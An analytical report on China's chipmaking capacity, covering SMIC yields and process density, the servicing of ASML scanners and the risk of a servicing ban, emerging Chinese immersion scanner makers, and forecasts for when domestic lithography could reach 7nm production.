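Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported in September 2023 that SMIC's defect density was "allegedly" about 0.14. They gave no unit, but the industry normally measures defects per square centimetre. They got the number from sources in China, called such evidence hearsay, and looked for physical signs to support it. The transistors and lower wiring in SMIC's chip looked clean under a microscope, and users' tests showed little variation between phones. Patel and colleagues concluded that the yield was good and dismissed claims that it was 10 percent. Tom's Hardware repeated the 0.14 figure in 2026, but it cited SemiAnalysis, so this is not a second measurement.

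For a large AI chip of 6.65 square centimetres, an assumed size, the formula gives a yield of 39 percent. Smaller chips do much better:

| Defects per square centimetre | Phone chip, 1.4 cm² | Large AI chip, 6.65 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (about TSMC's level, per SemiAnalysis) | 91% | 63% |
| 0.14 (reported for SMIC in 2023) | 82% | 39% |
| 0.24 (illustrative) | 71% | 20% |

About 80 of the large chips fit on a 300 mm wafer, so a yield of 39 percent gives about 31 working chips per wafer. AEI puts Huawei's 2026 target at 1.6 million logic dies, meaning individual pieces of silicon. At 39 percent yield, that would take about 51,000 wafers, or 4,200 a month. Even a 20 percent yield would require only about 8,300 a month, less than half of Nikkei's upper figure for current output. Phone chips also use capacity on these lines, and ten million of them would take about 27,000 wafers.

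The formula does not account for chips that have no fatal defect but are lost because they run too slowly or use too much power. Patel and colleagues considered this loss more important than defects but had no figure for it. The formula also omits the common practice of switching off a faulty part of an AI chip and selling the chip as a slower product.

Huawei could get more from each wafer by using smaller dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) examines a scenario in which Huawei uses advanced packaging to combine smaller dies and foundries such as SMIC double their wafer capacity, which is much less than the fivefold increase Nikkei reported. At 0.14 defects, a wafer gives about 110 working dies of half the size, enough for 55 pairs. That is about three quarters more than the 31 large chips, before packaging losses.

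### What SMIC's newest process can do

SMIC calls its first three 7nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. It has used N+2 for Huawei's phone chips since 2023, and N+3 for the Kirin 9030, the phone processor Huawei introduced in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that N+3 was a scaled version of the 7nm-class process, rather than a 5nm process as observers had speculated, and was well short of the commercial 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

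Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3, compared with 107.7 million on TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm-class process. The finest wires on N+3 repeat every 32.5 nm, about 19 percent closer than on N+2. That spacing requires two rounds of spacer patterning, while the next two layers of wiring, at 38 and 40 nm, still need only one. SMIC matched the density of N6, but its process is harder to control, and the Huawei chip made with it uses far more power than current rivals. Apple's low-power cores, for example, do 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using less than a quarter of the power, though chip design explains part of that difference.

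By density, SMIC has no 5nm-class process in production. In 2023, Patel and colleagues expected N+3 to exceed 130 million transistors per square millimetre and to give Huawei a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026. For now, forecasts that combine "7nm and 5nm" capacity in China are forecasts of 7nm-class capacity.

Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible successor, N+4, that would reach about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, on par with TSMC's first 5nm process. It would need two rounds of spacers on at least one more wiring layer, and less space between transistors. They think each change is plausible by itself, but that combining them would be harder than going from N+2 to N+3.

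A 5nm-class process also takes more scanner time. TSMC's version uses more than ten EUV layers, each replacing three to five immersion masks. McLellan (2020), in *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5*, estimated from TSMC's charts that the process has about 75 masks and would have needed over 100 without EUV. That is at least 20 more than the 80 passes at 7nm, and most of the extra passes would be immersion exposures. If a 7nm-class wafer needs 40 immersion exposures and a 5nm-class wafer needs 60, the same scanners would print a third fewer wafers.

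Overlay may also limit which scanners SMIC can use. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* gives ASML's overlay budget for scanners at 5nm as 1.9 nm, which the NXT:2000i met. ASML rates the NXT:1980Fi at 2.5 nm when different machines print the two layers. A factory can get tighter overlay by sending each wafer back to the same scanner, but then wafers have to queue for it. Patel and colleagues thought the NXT:1980i family was good enough for 5nm at acceptable yields. If they are wrong, SMIC would have to print the most demanding layers on the newer models, of which China has only about 28.

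Patel and colleagues calculated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography was about 30 percent of the total cost, so the whole process would cost up to about 20 percent more, before any loss of yield. AEI's estimate of the extra cost is higher, at 40 to 50 percent. If AEI's 20 percent yield is also right, that estimate must be per wafer, because a 20 percent yield alone would triple the cost of a working chip compared with a 60 percent yield.

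The 20 percent figure is weakly supported. AEI's source is a March 2025 TechPowerUp news item with a headline describing SMIC as "reportedly on track to finalize" its 5nm process that year. The figure therefore describes a process still in development, months before the Kirin 9030 went on sale. AEI also gives no chip size, which makes the yield hard to interpret. A 20 percent yield implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre on a large AI chip, less than twice the level reported for N+2, but about 1.15 on a chip the size of the Kirin 9030.

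Even so, N+3 may well have poor yields. A TechInsights analyst, quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, expected "significant yield challenges" because of N+3's closely spaced wiring. For a large AI chip on N+3, a 20 percent yield is a reasonable pessimistic case, but nobody has published a measurement.

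## Keeping the scanners running and replacing them with Chinese ones

Any estimate of what SMIC can print assumes that its scanners keep working as well as they do now. That depends on regular maintenance, and ASML still does the hardest part.

### What a scanner needs from its maker

A scanner drifts out of adjustment as it runs. Its light source is a gas laser whose electrodes wear away with every pulse. The 193 nm light gradually damages the lenses, and the stage that carries the wafer must position it to within a few nanometres thousands of times an hour. Factories therefore recalibrate their scanners regularly, replace worn parts at set intervals, and update the software when they change a process.

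According to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, Chinese factories can do the daily upkeep of their scanners themselves but still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules, trace difficult faults, and repair or replace major parts. AEI says the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML staff on site.

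ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink said that the company could still service most of its machines in China, but not with American spare parts that fall under export controls, as Tom's Hardware reports. The US government has wanted a stricter rule for years. Fortune (2024) reported in April that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that China had bought before the Dutch controls. The Dutch government has not imposed a general ban on servicing.

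ASML's 2024 accounts give a rough idea of how much Chinese customers pay for support. China provided 36 percent of the company's €28.3 billion total revenue, or about €10.2 billion, and 41 percent of its €21.8 billion system sales, or about €8.9 billion. The remaining €1.3 billion or so must be servicing and upgrades. That figure covers dry scanners as well as immersion ones, but factories would not pay that much for work they could easily do themselves.

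Nobody has published a measurement of how fast a scanner's performance falls without ASML's support. The closest evidence is a remark that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, made at an event in November. He said that some other toolmakers' machines had already lost their official servicing and that the factories using them were still running normally (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*). He may have meant American makers of etching and deposition machines, which withdrew engineers from advanced Chinese factories after the October 2022 rule. Scanners would probably suffer more without servicing because, unlike those machines, they have to line up patterns to within a few nanometres.

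The loss would affect SMIC's advanced lines first, because multipatterned layers tolerate the least overlay error, but SMIC could strip some scanners for parts to keep others running. Suppose it had 20 scanners on 7nm-class chips, enough for about 50,000 wafers a month at 40 immersion exposures each. If it lost a tenth of its remaining scanners each year, it would have about 15 after three years and could still print 36,000 wafers a month. If it lost 30 percent a year, it would have about seven, enough for 17,000. Both rates are made up, but they show how much SMIC's output depends on the actual loss rate, which outsiders don't know.

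### Upgrades without ASML

Chinese factories have also been improving their older scanners. The Financial Times first reported this on 19 December 2025, in Eleanor Olcott's "China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines". The article's opening, which OODA Loop reproduces under the same title, attributes the claim to people familiar with the matter. According to Fudzilla, the factories bought better wafer stages, lenses and alignment sensors on the secondary market and fitted them to machines such as the NXT:1980i. Tom's Hardware adds that the work took place at several leading factories, including SMIC's, and relied partly on reverse engineering.

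A faster stage increases the number of wafers a scanner can process. ASML's versions of the NXT:1980 went from 275 to 330 wafers an hour, so an upgrade from the lower speed to the higher one would raise output by 20 percent. Better sensors reduce the number of chips that fail, and they can also save time by letting wafers move between scanners instead of queuing for one. The actual gain is unknown, but if the reports are right, Chinese engineers can already replace some of the parts that matter most for precision.

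### Would a servicing ban work?

AEI wants the Dutch to end servicing of every scanner in China that can make near-frontier chips. It argues that, with continued servicing, the existing fleet "could remain operational indefinitely". That is plausible, but AEI doesn't estimate how much a ban would reduce output or how soon.

ASML opposes a ban for two reasons. Fouquet says that if ASML left, someone else would immediately service its machines under another brand, and ASML would no longer know how they are running. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Reuters, as relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

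Both men have a commercial interest. 虎嗅网 reports that Bank of America estimated a complete ban on selling and servicing immersion scanners in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating profit by 16 to 17 percent. The article later mistakenly attributes the revenue loss to servicing alone, but the bank's scenario also includes lost sales.

Fouquet's first claim is probably true of routine repairs but harder to believe of a failed lens or laser, because no Chinese company makes a proven replacement for either. Used parts would cover some failures, but their supply is finite.

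Dassen's claim has some support from outside the company. In TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* (September 2026), Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan says that restrictions could push Chinese factories to work with local scanner makers, which would then improve much faster than expected. Funding is available, since the third phase of China's national chip fund has $48 billion to invest and lithography is one of its targets. Chinese scanner makers mainly lack customers willing to lose wafers on an unproven machine. A ban on sales would give them some of those customers, while a ban on servicing alone would mostly create work for repair companies, at least until the ASML machines began to fail.

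@lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer, goes further than ASML, arguing that the company's departure would leave about 350 scanners for Aishengna, a Chinese state-owned scanner maker, to service and copy part by part. It would also expose the machines' operating data, which ASML uses to improve its designs and even the factories cannot see.

The claim about copying seems overstated. Chinese companies already own these scanners and can physically take them apart. AI Futures Project cites a Reuters report that about 100 recent graduates were reverse-engineering components for China's EUV project. Yet China's leading immersion scanner reportedly still uses a German lens, so years of access to ASML's machines have not been enough to copy the optics.

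The argument about data is stronger, because engineers who service hundreds of scanners learn which parts fail, how errors build up and which corrections work. No one can learn that by dismantling a single machine. How much the engineers would learn depends on whether they could get past ASML's software locks and whether the old machines would run well enough to provide useful data. The argument also gives more reason to worry about a long ban than a short one.

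A ban could also deprive Washington of a possible source of information. ASML's engineers regularly visit these factories, so the company is one of the few outsiders that may know where the scanners are and how they are used. A licensing system would keep some of that contact if officials approved repairs at older-generation factories and refused upgrades at advanced ones. However, engineers who learn to repair a scanner in one factory can do the same in another.

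### The companies building Chinese scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 to build Chinese DUV scanners. In the early 2010s it sold about $50 million worth of a 248 nm machine, then dropped it for lack of interest. In 2011 it built a prototype of the SSA600, a dry 193 nm scanner for 90nm chips that never sold in quantity. The evidence for its 28nm immersion scanner is thin. A shareholder announced one in December 2023 but soon deleted the post. A government contract two years later was for a 248 nm scanner for 110nm chips, though some took it to be for the immersion scanner.

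SMEE did better with simpler machines for chip packaging. In *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* (2026), the Dutch technology journalist René Raaijmakers reports that AMIES, which took over this business, claims to have 500 machines in use, and that well-informed industry sources consider them at least as reliable as the market leader's. Raaijmakers still thinks SMEE is unlikely to master immersion quickly after struggling with dry scanners.

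Yuliangsheng seems to be ahead of it. This Shanghai company is an affiliate of SiCarrier, an equipment maker that AI Futures Project describes as a Huawei spin-off, though Huawei denies any affiliation. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's 28nm immersion scanner since 2025, and according to TNW, SMIC combines the machine with multipatterning to reach 7nm. Huawei is also testing the scanner on its own lines. TNW, citing the Financial Times, says Yuliangsheng expects to build 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026.

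The third company, Shanghai Aishengna, appeared in the press only in July. The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai would make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters report by Potkin, identified the company, citing a single unnamed source. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). The source said the company had taken in teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and corporate records show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

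The five machines and the 12 may therefore overlap, so adding them could count some twice. The 12 may also include dry scanners. TNW treats the relationship between the companies as unsettled because none of them has commented on it.

### Prototypes, deliveries and saleable wafers

In the July reports, "mass production" meant that a company had begun building the machines, whether or not a factory could use them. A prototype only has to print a pattern, but a machine that prints saleable wafers also has to hold its overlay and run reliably for months, at a speed that justifies the space it takes up. Raaijmakers writes that the first wafers from ASML's own immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects, partly because moving the wafer quickly creates bubbles in the water, and that ASML needed years to fix this. A delivered machine may spend a long time in testing.

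SMIC and other factories have bought some Chinese immersion scanners and are testing them, but they still use ASML's machines for production, TNW reports. Potkin's source said the Aishengna machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. A supply-chain executive quoted by Nikkei described local lithography as "still a blank spot".

Raaijmakers suspects that any working Chinese immersion scanner prints only a few wafers an hour. He puts the minimum for a commercial machine at about 100, while ASML's best exceed 300. The table shows what the 25 machines that Aishengna reportedly plans for 2026 and 2027 could produce at different speeds. It assumes that they spend half their time exposing wafers and that each 7nm-class wafer needs 40 immersion exposures.

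| Wafers per hour, each machine | Equivalent number of ASML scanners at 300 an hour | 7nm-class wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2,300 |
| 50 | 4 | 11,400 |
| 100 | 8 | 22,800 |

At 100 wafers an hour, 25 Chinese machines would process only about as many wafers as eight of ASML's, but that would still be enough to double China's reported output of advanced chips. Low speed alone is therefore no reason to dismiss them. The bigger doubt is whether they could hold 7nm-class overlay at that speed and run half the time, which would be difficult for a first model.

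Even if Chinese scanners never print a 7nm-class layer, they could help SMIC by taking over work at 28nm. The 25 machines could free about eight ASML scanners for advanced chips this way. Adding Chinese scanners to an existing line would be difficult, though, because the layers they print would have to align with layers that ASML's machines printed. Raaijmakers gives this as one reason Nikon has won so little of the market, even though its scanners are cheaper than ASML's and at least as capable.

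### The parts and chemicals China still imports

The Yuliangsheng scanner uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, two people told the Financial Times. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but industry insiders told the newspaper that the lenses could be bought second-hand in China. If they come from used ASML scanners, each new Chinese machine uses up an old one, so production cannot grow much. Two funds with links to Huawei have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which is trying to make precision optics. One of them paid only about $15 million for its 37 percent stake, while Zeiss's semiconductor division had revenue of €4.1 billion in 2024.

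Light sources are the other weak point. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, Japan's Gigaphoton and the American company Coherent hold more than 80 percent of the market for 193nm lasers, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing RSLaser has a prototype that fires 4,000 pulses a second and suits scanners for 90nm and 65nm chips. Chinese media say the company is working with SMEE on a source for a 28nm machine. Lin says building a light source is easy, but keeping it stable at high power is hard.

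Japan could restrict SMIC's output even if SMIC used entirely Chinese scanners, because they would still need the Japanese coating tracks and photoresist that SMIC already depends on. Kingsemi, the Chinese track maker, is now aiming for 14nm. The resist maker Nata Opto-electronic passed a customer's qualification tests in 2020 but has sold little since. Another, Xuzhou B&C, says that its immersion resists work at 45nm to 28nm and can be extended to 14nm. Its chairman expects mass production of China's most important advanced resists to take another five years. Resist also deteriorates in storage, so factories can't stockpile it for years as they can scanners.

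### When Chinese scanners might be ready

The most explicit forecast is from AI Futures Project, which estimated in June 2026 when Chinese immersion scanners would make 7nm chips in large-scale commercial production. It took its timing from ASML and the wider industry, using two methods:

- The first compares whole industries. The world took 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's start in 2002 gives 2032. Measuring instead from ASML's first 248 nm scanner in 1991 gives a gap of 27 years, and adding that to SMEE's equivalent in 2011 gives 2038.
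- The second compares machines. AI Futures Project judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was similar to what ASML had in 2007. ASML needed eight more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC started 7nm production three years after that. The same intervals give 2033 and 2036 for China.

The results cluster around 2035. They depend on a single precedent, ASML, and China's position is better in some ways and worse in others. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, can hire people who have built these machines, and have AI systems to help with software and simulation. But their suppliers are much weaker than ASML's were, and the chipmakers they can test with are less experienced.

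Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. This prediction and the 2035 estimate could both be right, because such machines could exist several years before factories used many of them for 7nm chips. A group of Chinese academics and equipment executives has proposed a similar sequence for the government's current five-year plan to 2030, with stable 28nm and 14nm production on domestic equipment but only trial operation of a domestic 7nm line.

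UBS is less optimistic. TNW reports that in September 2026 UBS estimated that Chinese lithography was roughly where ASML had been in 2004. Starting the AI Futures Project's second method from that point gives an estimate of 2037 to 2040.

@lithos_graphein thinks that China might never develop a replacement while ASML keeps selling it some immersion scanners, because factories will always prefer ASML's. Nikon's sales support this. It sold 11 immersion scanners in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. But Nikon was competing for customers who could buy from ASML. When ASML couldn't supply enough of its simplest scanners during the pandemic, TSMC bought similar ones from Canon. SMIC might likewise switch to Chinese scanners under a sales ban, and Beijing can also order it to.

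The AI Futures Project made its forecast before the July production reports, but the reports should hardly change it. The project had already assumed that Yuliangsheng had shipped some early machines and was aiming for mass production in 2027. It expected the 2027 model to resemble the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2009. ASML took six years to get from the NXT:1950i to the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began 7nm production nine years after the NXT:1950i came out. The same intervals, counted from 2027, again give 2033 for a Chinese equivalent of the NXT:1980Di and 2036 for 7nm production on Chinese scanners.

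A ban on ASML's sales would be a better reason to expect Chinese scanners sooner, because it would force SMIC to run far more wafers through them. Repeat orders from SMIC for Chinese scanners it has already used in production would be another.
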